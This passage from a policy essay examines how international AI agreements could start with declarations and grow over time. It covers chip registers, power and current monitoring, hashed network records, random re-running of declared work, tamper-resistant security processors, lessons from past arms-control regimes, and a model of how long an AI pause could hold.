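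A leader has one good reason to share even the second kind. An uncontrolled Chinese system could harm Americans too, so the United States may benefit if Chinese developers learn to avoid a particular failure. In the 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about the locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered the United States. But those locks did not make the weapons more powerful, whereas many lessons about controlling AI also help developers build more capable systems.

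McGuire's ceiling describes the present relationship, and relations can change faster than technology policymakers usually assume. The channel has coexisted with open rivalry. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, and three days later Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety. However, neither government had yet been asked to disclose anything, so the first incident will be a much harder test than the summit was.

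## Equipment and records that could verify AI rules not yet agreed

Inspectors can find traces of past work in a uranium plant years later, but chips retain no comparable traces. Once a training run ends, most of the evidence of what the chips did is in files that the operator chose to save and can edit or delete.

A regime that is meant to grow needs records and equipment that can verify rules not yet agreed. Suppose governments agree in 2029 that nobody may train models on certain virology data. They could check a model from 2027 only if somebody had recorded its training at the time, in a form the developer couldn't later alter. For later models, they would need equipment they could adapt to the new rule. Governments that cannot agree on limits today could still decide what to record and what equipment to install.

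### Chip registers and power meters

A register of chips reveals the least. Factories report each chip they make, and its owners report when they sell or move it. Inspectors can count the chips in declared buildings and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could begin immediately. A register could support a duty to report large clusters now and a limit on their size later.

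A register of AI chips is hard to reconstruct later. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But a separate search for large data centres located the buildings housing about 15% of the chips. Harack and colleagues advise governments to start tracking chips now, even if each government keeps its data to itself.

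Power meters give some idea of how hard the chips are working. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates them as ready for coarse detection, but a climate simulation can draw as much power as an AI training run. Estimating the amount of computation is also difficult, because the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads,

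largest hidden work = declared work × (highest honest cost − lowest cost) ÷ lowest cost of hidden work

Suppose a data centre declares 100 units of work, each of which could plausibly take between 1 and 1.5 joules. An operator who does the work with 100 joules can use another 50 without arousing suspicion. If hidden work takes 0.5 joules a unit and the chips have spare time, those 50 joules are enough for another 100 units.

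In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden work a power meter could miss on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. Power metering alone is therefore weak, but the figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions.

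A sensor that measures the current supplied to each chip can reveal more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 drew over 23.4 hours. Software learned the patterns of permitted work (answering requests and idling) and flagged departures from them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a small model on a single chip, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat the detector.

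Two earlier studies, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), trained their software on examples of forbidden work instead. Kimpson reports that the software reached 97% and 98% accuracy in ordinary tests but did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises. Learning only the permitted patterns also suits a regime whose rules may change, because if governments later permit a new kind of work, inspectors can record its pattern and add it to the list.

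That recording has to be complete and genuine. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the alarm sounded during almost all idle time, which would alert inspectors to the mistake. But if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the software may miss later training without warning. Inspectors could also store today's readings and analyse them again later with better software, as seismologists did with old recordings of Soviet tests. They would still need a reliable recording of permitted work on the same chips for comparison.

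### Sealed records of network traffic

A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changed data gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash. If a company hands over the hash of a file today, which cryptographers call a commitment, it cannot later pass off another file as the original.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The devices hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the operator stores the traffic. Months later, inspectors can pick some hashes and demand the data behind them, which the operator delivers to a secure facility. An operator who cannot produce matching data fails the check.

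The design aims to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the building. It does not prevent the work itself, and inspectors still need to make sure the building has no other connections. Harack and colleagues caution that someone who can read everything crossing the boundary may not understand all of it.

The main advantage for a growing regime is that the device can be installed before anyone knows the future rule. Governments could first require operators to keep the records and answer a few trial challenges. If they later banned AI help with certain weapons research, inspectors could check stored requests and answers against the new rule. The drawback is that operators would have to store a great deal of data for as long as the agreement required.

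Network equipment could also enforce a cruder rule. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry answers to users but would be too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors would not need to see the operator's code.

### Re-running a random sample

A hash shows that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. Inspectors can test it by repeating some of the declared work on computers they trust and comparing the results. They choose the items at random after the operator has committed to the records, so the operator cannot prepare only those items. If a share f of the items breaks a rule and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of catching at least one violation is

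1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the work breaks the rule, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the share were 0.1%, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total amount of work, so a data centre with a billion items needs about as many as one with a million.

The formula holds only if each check detects any violation it examines. If checks miss half of them, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to about 78%. Sampling also works badly for rare violations. If ten requests out of ten million seek help with a weapon, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding one. Random checks therefore suit rules about bulk activity, such as training, much better than rules that a single conversation can break.

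Re-running work can also help to verify a compute limit. In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the operator accounts for its chips' time, and the unverified time must be too short for a forbidden run. The training run in the earlier example kept 10,000 chips busy for 90 days and used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors can verify 95% of the chips' time at a data centre of that size, the remaining 5% could still supply about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but above the 10²⁴ at which MIRI proposes a ban, so governments that lower a threshold also have to improve the accounts.

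AI computations are hard to repeat exactly because tiny rounding differences between runs can change the result. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatch, which a cheater may be able to exploit.

### Reports from the chips themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor beside each AI chip, with both inside a case that detects tampering. The second processor reads the data and instructions that pass in and out of the chip, and can sign statements about them. The second processors of many chips could combine their reports into one claim, for example that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. If somebody forces a case open, the device erases its signing key, so it can no longer produce credible reports.

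At first the processors might report only each chip's approximate location. New software could later make them report training compute, or halt a large training run until the model had passed a safety test. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip's owner, a group of governments or others could control the rules. The processor could require regular software updates, for instance every three months, and block the chip if one didn't arrive.

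Equipment could be built to accept new rules later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which an update takes effect only if enough of the parties named in advance approve it. An update can also change the rules for approving later ones. If chips had to receive updates to keep working, and every update needed unanimous consent, one government could disable everyone's chips by withholding its consent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider requiring a supermajority instead, and using a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

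### A data centre that both sides trust

Many of these checks eventually require somebody to open sensitive files. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The operator sends in its model or records, the inspectors send in tests they also want to keep secret, and only the result leaves the centre. The centre could start by re-running samples of declared work. With new tests, it could later check whether a model gives dangerous help with biology or whether its training data included forbidden material.

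This method is the most intrusive because a company's most valuable files would sit in a building it doesn't control. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can build such a facility, and that experts do not believe any current civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. The operator would also want proof that the secret tests look only for violations. IFP describes a related idea in which a trusted AI system inspects the files, gives a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then has its memory wiped.

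### Cryptographic escrow

A government can also use hashes to commit to a whole declaration at once and reveal it in parts. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a method, designed with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea feared handing over a list of targets.

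1. The government divides a map of its territory into squares about a mile across. For each square it writes an entry that describes any relevant site or states that there is none. North Korea would need about 151,200 entries for an expected 100 to 200 sites.
2. It adds a secret random number to each entry and calculates the hash. Without the random number, outsiders could hash the words "no site" and see which squares matched.
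3. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It publishes only that final hash, which fits on a piece of paper.
4. As talks progress, it opens one entry at a time and supplies the hashes that link the entry to the published one. For North Korea, 18 would be enough. Inspectors then visit the site, and the other entries stay sealed.
5. If the other side suspects a particular place, it names the square and the government opens that entry. If the entry lists the site, inspectors can visit later. If it does not, they need a special inspection to find out what is there.

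A government could seal a list of its AI data centres, chips and large training runs in the same way. In 2029 the published hash would prove that the list dated from 2026, before anyone knew which entries would matter, but not that the list was true. Harack and colleagues warn that a sealed declaration might be a lie if nobody opens any of it, so the other side or a random draw should determine which parts to open. Naming a square also reveals what the challenger's intelligence services suspect. And a special inspection still needs the host's cooperation, which North Korea refused in 1993.

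Harack and colleagues suggest several ways to tighten such an arrangement gradually. For example, governments could open their records after a two-year delay at first, then a one-year delay, and eventually with no delay. The delay protects recent secrets, but two years is a long time in AI. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth over those two years, before inspectors see the record.

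Governments could also exempt a limited number of sites or computing jobs and reduce that number later. Even the exemptions would reveal some information, such as roughly how much computing the armed forces use.

The inspectors could change as well. A neutral body might make the first visits and pass its reports to the rival government after a delay. The delay would shrink until the two sides inspected each other directly. National inspectors could instead hand over to an international agency, as countries that exported reactors did to the IAEA. In each case, the agreement has to specify who can shorten the delay or cut the exemptions. If every change needs consensus, the opening terms may last for decades, like the troop thresholds in the Vienna Document.

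### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors choose their random checks from a list of declared work, so they have no chance of picking work done on undeclared chips. The arithmetic holds only if inspectors know about all the chips that matter, or if the hidden ones are too few for an operator to break the rule with. Otherwise, an operator can pass every check at a declared site and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

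Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, a hidden site of that size could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. They conclude that as thresholds fall, finding hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring known sites or tracking new chips does.

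If inspectors tracked all new chips from the factory, they would only have to search for those sold before tracking began. Each month of delay adds to the number they may have to find. The register is therefore probably the most urgent of these records, although it shows the least about what AI developers are doing. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to look for unreported data centres abroad, because the technical checks are of little use if a rival might have large ones that it has not reported.

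### How ready the methods are

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Could begin immediately (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Demonstration device that hashes network traffic | A small engineering team for a few months (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| One type of security processor, fitted to existing chips | Under two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Compute meters inside new chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to become widespread (Ansari) |
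| Working checks at a few key data centres | About one year in a crash programme (Harack and colleagues) |
| Stronger checks that cover more chips | One to three years of intense effort (Harack and colleagues) |

Most of these estimates assume a serious effort that has only just begun. In August 2026 IFP wrote that no AI verification technology was mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people were working on the problem. Ansari compared 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least developed. Even on the fastest schedule, meters inside new chips would not be widespread until about 2032, but according to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to fully automate AI research by 2028. Equipment that inspectors can attach to existing chips therefore deserves priority.

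Some of this equipment now exists as prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network devices with re-running work on a rack of H200 chips. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in presenting the field as promising, but the policy of publishing failures makes the testbed's results more credible.

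IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led by industry and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would fund research teams and give them access to hardware, since one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. It would also coordinate a pilot data centre to show whether the separate devices work together at an acceptable cost. Two federal research agencies would run their own programmes, one modelled on Project Vela.

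The most useful part of the plan may be a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use small clusters. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. They would have more reason to look for the easiest way to defeat a detector than researchers who test their own.

### The risk of espionage and surveillance

If governments can update a device to check new rules, someone might also update it to steal secrets or shut down a rival's chips. A government has reason to worry about this even if it trusts the current rules. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can fully examine the most advanced chips after manufacture without destroying them. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise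 information and power, which is also a danger within a country.

Rival governments could make a hidden weakness harder to slip in by designing the device together, publishing its code and justifying each design choice. If they cannot cooperate that closely, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc make its own security processor and that every device contain both. The device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. Aarne and Petrie argue that the added cost of a second processor would be tolerable if the security equipment were cheap compared with the chip.

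Inspectors could also dismantle a random sample of finished devices. If they examine one in a thousand and somebody has tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one of those is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sampling at this rate would help against mass tampering, but it would probably miss a handful of altered devices, and a thief may need only one to copy a model.

Requiring mutual consent for updates would protect each government from hostile changes, but it would also let any one of them block a new rule. The network devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose partly avoid this problem, because governments can apply new rules to the stored traffic without changing the devices. The operator can also see everything the devices send to inspectors. Governments would still have to agree on who may demand the stored data and which tests to run on it.

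## What allowed regimes to grow, what stopped them, and the design choices for AI

The table shows how many years passed between each regime's first working arrangement and the first change that clearly widened it. Choosing those two dates sometimes takes judgement.

| Regime and first scope | Who could widen it | Vote | Ratification | Years to first major widening | Trigger | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
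| Safeguards on small reactors, 1961 | IAEA Board | Majority | No, but each country had to sign an agreement | 3 | Larger reactors and Soviet support | None |
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Both governments | Both | No | 8 | Arms talks | Missile treaty notices ended with the INF treaty in 2019 |
| Safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, 1972 | IAEA Board, then each country | Majority | Only for the 1997 protocol | 20 | Iraq's secret programme | Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021 |
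| 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, 1974 | Both governments | Both | Yes | 16 | New Soviet leadership, joint experiment | None |
| Notice of European military exercises, 1975 | All participants | Consensus | No | 11 | New Soviet leadership | Russia suspended inspections in 2022 |
| Exchange of seismic data, 1984 | Expert group, later the test ban's signatories | Consensus | Only for inspections | 11 | End of the Cold War | Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but kept its stations |
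| Argentine-Brazilian nuclear declarations, 1985 | Both governments | Both | Yes | 6 | New presidents | None |
| Biological weapons forms, 1986 | All members | Consensus | Only for inspections | 5 for more forms, never for inspections | Scheduled review | Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 |
| Limits on CFCs, 1987 | All members | Two-thirds, with majorities of developing and developed countries | Only to add a gas | 3 | Stronger science, cheaper substitutes | None |
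| Chemical stockpiles and listed chemicals, 1997 | The treaty's timetable | Two-thirds to stop it | No | 3 | Set date | US law of 1998 lets the president refuse challenge inspections |
| US reporting order on AI, 2023 | Secretary of Commerce | None | No | Never | None | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU duties for AI models, 2025 | European Commission | Parliament or Council can block | No | 1 for enforcement, not yet for the threshold | Set date | Rules for high-risk systems postponed in 2026 |
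| California and New York AI laws, 2026 and 2027 | State legislatures | Ordinary law | No | Not yet | None | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Nobody named | None | No | Not yet | None | None |
| US-China AI incident channel, 2026 | Both governments | Both | No | Not yet | None | None |

### Six explanations and their exceptions

Adding reactors or tightening chemical limits by vote took regimes about three years. Letting foreigners inspect new places generally took 6 to 20 years and followed either a shock or a change of leaders. The chemical weapons treaty was quicker because its members had already accepted factory inspections when they joined. The pattern is fairly consistent, but fifteen cases can't prove a rule, especially when most are well known because something happened in them.

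A broad founding mandate helped the IAEA's Board extend safeguards quickly in the 1960s. President Biden's order gave the Commerce Secretary even more discretion over the AI reporting thresholds, but that discretion had no effect before the next president revoked the order.

Permanent technical staff can have a proposal ready when governments become willing to act. The IAEA had such staff in 1991, but the biological weapons treaty did not. The exception is Europe, where governments agreed on military inspections in 1986 without a permanent secretariat.

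A timetable is more reliable in a treaty than in domestic law. Inspections of chemical factories began in 2000 under a treaty's automatic timetable, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by amending its own law.

Outside shocks led to wider nuclear safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and to additions to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals after the Salisbury poisoning. But Russia's admission of a biological weapons programme in 1992 was just as serious and led to no inspections. In 2005, the IAEA closed a loophole in its safeguards for states with small quantities of nuclear material, without a scandal to prompt it.

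Reactor suppliers used their leverage to make many buyers accept safeguards. They had no such leverage over the enrichment plants that Argentina and Brazil built with their own technology. China's effort to build its own supply of AI chips could weaken American leverage in the same way.

New leaders took office before the most intrusive inspections began in Europe, at the nuclear test sites and in South America. Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book on arms control that domestic upheaval helps because it makes rivals less certain about each other. Governments that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception may take a chance on intensive verification. But a new president also ended AI reporting requirements in the United States in 2025. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt model talks in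 which one government may soon lose office, so the other cannot assume that a successor will honour the deal.

A single powerful member can also undo most of these arrangements. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned treaties, which covered intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023, and the treaty has since expired without a successor.

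### Starting with a few committed members

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that an organisation can end up with stricter rules if the most cooperative governments start it and admit others later. Suppose five governments want 10, 8, 6, 2 and 1 inspections a year. If all five join at once and decide by majority, they settle on 6, the middle preference. If the first three start alone, they choose 8. The other two may later accept 8 to get the benefits of membership. If lowering the number takes four votes out of five, it stays at 8, because only three members want fewer.

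*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the global trade agreement GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, affected trade most when they had the fewest members, which offers some support for a tradeoff between breadth and depth. But Gilligan (2004) argues that this tradeoff exists only if all members must adopt the same policy. The ozone treaty avoided much of it by giving developing countries more time to comply.

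Gilligan also notes that the ozone treaty came into force with only 29 countries and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption. For an AI treaty, the members' share of computing power matters more than their number. A treaty among ten enthusiastic countries with few chips could test procedures, but the United States and China would learn little about each other from it.

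### Agreements that expire so that governments can revise them

Governments often don't know how an agreement will turn out for them. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models governments that learn this from experience and then renegotiate. A short first term limits what each government can lose if it has guessed wrong. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested the idea on a random sample of agreements and found that governments set an end date more often when uncertainty was high.

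The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Koremenos (2019) explains in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that they could all accept the first quotas because the agreement would soon expire. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

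Haftel and Thompson (2018) likewise argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that governments revise investment treaties once they learn what their commitments mean in practice, notably through arbitration. An AI agreement is at least as uncertain as a coffee quota, so a short first term seems sensible, but every expiry gives a member an easy chance to leave.

### Why governments refuse to be watched

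Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask when a deal can survive if one side might arm in secret. Leaving out the lower weight that governments give to the future, the condition for a deal without inspections is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which the cheating side loses whether the programme succeeds or is detected. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt.

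Suppose λ is 20%, S is 40, G is 100 and k is 2. The right side is 18. If spies and satellites give a 10% chance of detection, the left side is 11.2, so cheating is worthwhile. The deal holds once the chance of detection reaches about 31%. Inspections could raise the chance to that level, but if the transparency-security tradeoff is severe, no level of inspection satisfies both governments.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces needed inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. A large AI data centre is hard to hide, like a battleship, but it can switch between civilian and military work, like an aircraft factory, and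 can do so within hours.

Coe and Vaynman also help explain why new leaders mattered. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" of Soviet missile sites, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. Later negotiators limited the most intrusive monitoring to one factory, using a new sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Gorbachev's government had meanwhile come to see inspection as less dangerous, having concluded that the Soviet military was resisting it mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

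Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors and better remote sensors could ease the problem. Neutrality is hard to guarantee, though, since American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq.

### The case against starting small

**Governments may refuse to join because they fear later expansion.** Fearing this, industrial countries insisted in 1971 on a veto over changes to their safeguards agreements. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* adds that countries expecting to become more powerful have a particular reason to avoid terms that make it hard to leave, because they could get a better deal later. China may expect to become more powerful in AI.

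The ozone treaty allows binding votes only on chemicals already listed, which suggests that a government can accept a power to expand a regime if it knows how far that power can go.

**Weak monitoring may give false assurance**, as routine inspections in Iraq did before 1991. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States avoids confronting violations to protect the agreement, and keeps observing the terms long after its opponents have stopped.

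Inspectors can reduce the first danger by reporting exactly what they checked. Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is accurate, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Inspectors in a new AI regime could assess correctness long before they could assess completeness. NIPP's objection is harder to answer, because no inspection method makes a government willing to act on bad news. But the objection applies equally to strict treaties, and a violation of a reporting duty is easier to confront than a violation of a weapons limit.

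**A first deal may use up the political will for a broader one.** The 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and a treaty banning all tests took another 33 years. Argentina and Brazil were reassured by their joint inspectorate and never accepted the Additional Protocol.

By contrast, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely three years after agreeing the first limits. People could see that the first deal hadn't repaired the hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers such as DuPont would soon have substitutes to sell. An AI reporting regime wouldn't remove the dangers that led governments to create it, so pressure for further measures could continue. But politicians could point to the reports as proof that they had acted, and no comparable company yet profits from stricter AI rules.

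### A model of how quickly time runs out

AI may also change faster than governments can negotiate. Gan (2026) models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where two countries agree to pause AI development. The leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and the follower is six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable and continue safety research, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

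If the follower secretly restarted on the first day, it would catch up in 12 months. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it waited before cheating, its extra computing power would let it catch up faster, in 8.6 months after a one-year wait and 5.7 months after a two-year wait. The leader therefore has less time to respond the longer the follower waits, even though the leader's visible lead hasn't changed.

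Gan assumes that monitors discover cheating at random, at an average rate of m discoveries a month. The chance of catching a cheat within w months is then

1 − e^(−mw)

In the main example, honouring the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

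so m × w must be at least 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and a monitoring rate of m costs it 27 × m. Neither will therefore pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, the leader needs at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months, when enough monitoring starts to cost more than the pause is worth.

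| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the pause could not begin at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost.

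These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations. The model also treats being temporarily overtaken as decisive, although in its main example the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts. It includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the risk of exposing secrets. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time, which is low enough to deter cheating in the model but would reassure few governments.

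The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates. The time to respond shrinks in every variant Gan tries, except where the rivals had no time to begin with. This is a strong argument against a regime that takes ten years to grow, but a weaker argument against starting with declarations. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months of cooperation, and each month cut from the response time adds about four. Governments could work on reducing monitoring costs and responding faster before they agree to any pause.

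### What past inspections suggest for AI

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) used a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as national inspectors.

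The figures show what negotiators chose, not necessarily what worked best. Hundreds of countries can't easily arrange to inspect one another, so a large AI treaty would probably need its own inspectorate. An agreement between the United States and China alone could start without one, but it would then share the weakness of the Vienna Document, whose inspections depended on relations between the governments that carried them out.

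All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with satellites and other national monitoring come from two-country treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like a larger AI treaty to protect such monitoring too. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse one another.

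They point to two practical difficulties. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess countries, and discusses three in detail. A public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments rates high for feasibility because researchers could build one without permission. Wider voluntary reporting by AI companies rates medium because it depends on their goodwill. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre rates low because no international body has the authority to demand one.

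The inventory is the least feasible of the three but would be the most useful for verification, because inspectors could compare it with what they find. But the public database could expose missing entries from the first day, and the IAEA's method depends on comparing several sources.

None of these tools measures what an AI model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, whereas judging a model's abilities may require an evaluator as capable as the model. A first regime should therefore focus on chips and training runs.

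### A worked design that starts with declarations

Suppose the United States, China and ten other countries with large data centres agree to start with declarations and no limits on AI. The agreement runs for three years and creates a small secretariat. Each government would declare:

- the location, chip count and power supply of every site with more than about 10,000 advanced chips;
- every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, two weeks before it starts, and the total computation once it ends;
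- a hash of the training records, which the developer keeps;
- any serious AI incident that crosses a border, within 72 hours, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

Satellites can reliably find sites of this size, so rivals could notice if one were left off the list. A lower limit would cover more computing, but nobody could detect whether smaller sites had been left off. Governments could seal the entries for military sites and open them after a delay, which would protect secrets but leave the sites that worry rivals most unchecked at first.

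The training threshold would halve every eight months, roughly in step with improving algorithms, until it reached 10²⁴ FLOP after about 27 months. Stopping a scheduled cut, or making any other change between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, would take eight of the twelve votes, including those of the United States and China. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) similarly suggests permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI countries.

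Under this rule, neither power could stop the schedule, either alone or with a bloc of allies. However, a government that strongly objects to a cut to the threshold can only comply or leave. The fixed range should make that risk tolerable, because each government knows the lowest threshold it could face. The schedule would also cover many more models, some of them harmless. Later declarations would be harder to check, because 1,000 chips could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 29 days at a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

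Some powers would start automatically. From the first day, the secretariat could compare declarations with public records and satellite images, and ask for an explanation within ten days. After six months, a large mismatch between a site's declared chips and its power use would trigger a question, so no government would have to make an accusation. After a year, inspectors could count chips at declared sites, up to four times a year in each country, unless members voted to stop the visits by the same majority as above.

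Automatic powers save the months a new negotiation would take. But governments have to accept inspectors' visits before they know how the inspectors will behave, so some may refuse to join. Limiting inspectors to counting chips would expose little about the models, but it also wouldn't show what the chips are being used for.

**Powers that need new consent.** Each government would have to agree separately before inspectors could examine models, training data or code, search undeclared sites, or enforce a limit on training. Leaving these powers out is a serious drawback because they would do the most to reduce the danger, but including them would probably prevent any agreement in 2027. Members could shorten the later negotiation by drafting the text in advance and testing the equipment at a volunteer's data centre.

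Even with such consent, enforcement would be up to governments. Ansari notes that the IAEA cannot enforce its rules by itself and that an AI agency would face the same constraint.

**Disputes and exit.** Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the collapse of the missile treaty in 2019 that governments should raise suspected violations early and, where possible, in private, before public positions harden. Judging by NIPP's complaint, private talks can also hide a violation. A deadline would partly address both problems. The two governments would have 60 days to settle the matter, after which the secretariat would send the evidence to every member.

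A member could leave on six months' notice, and its declarations and any visits would continue until it left. A longer notice period would give rivals more time to respond but would make a rising power less willing to join. A government that meant to cheat could remain a member and do so secretly.

The agreement would end after three years unless members renewed it. By then the threshold would have been at its floor for about nine months, and members would have seen two years of visits. They could use that experience to negotiate wider powers, but any of them could let the agreement lapse. The duty to declare could continue for one more year while talks went on, so that a late negotiation would not end the monitoring.
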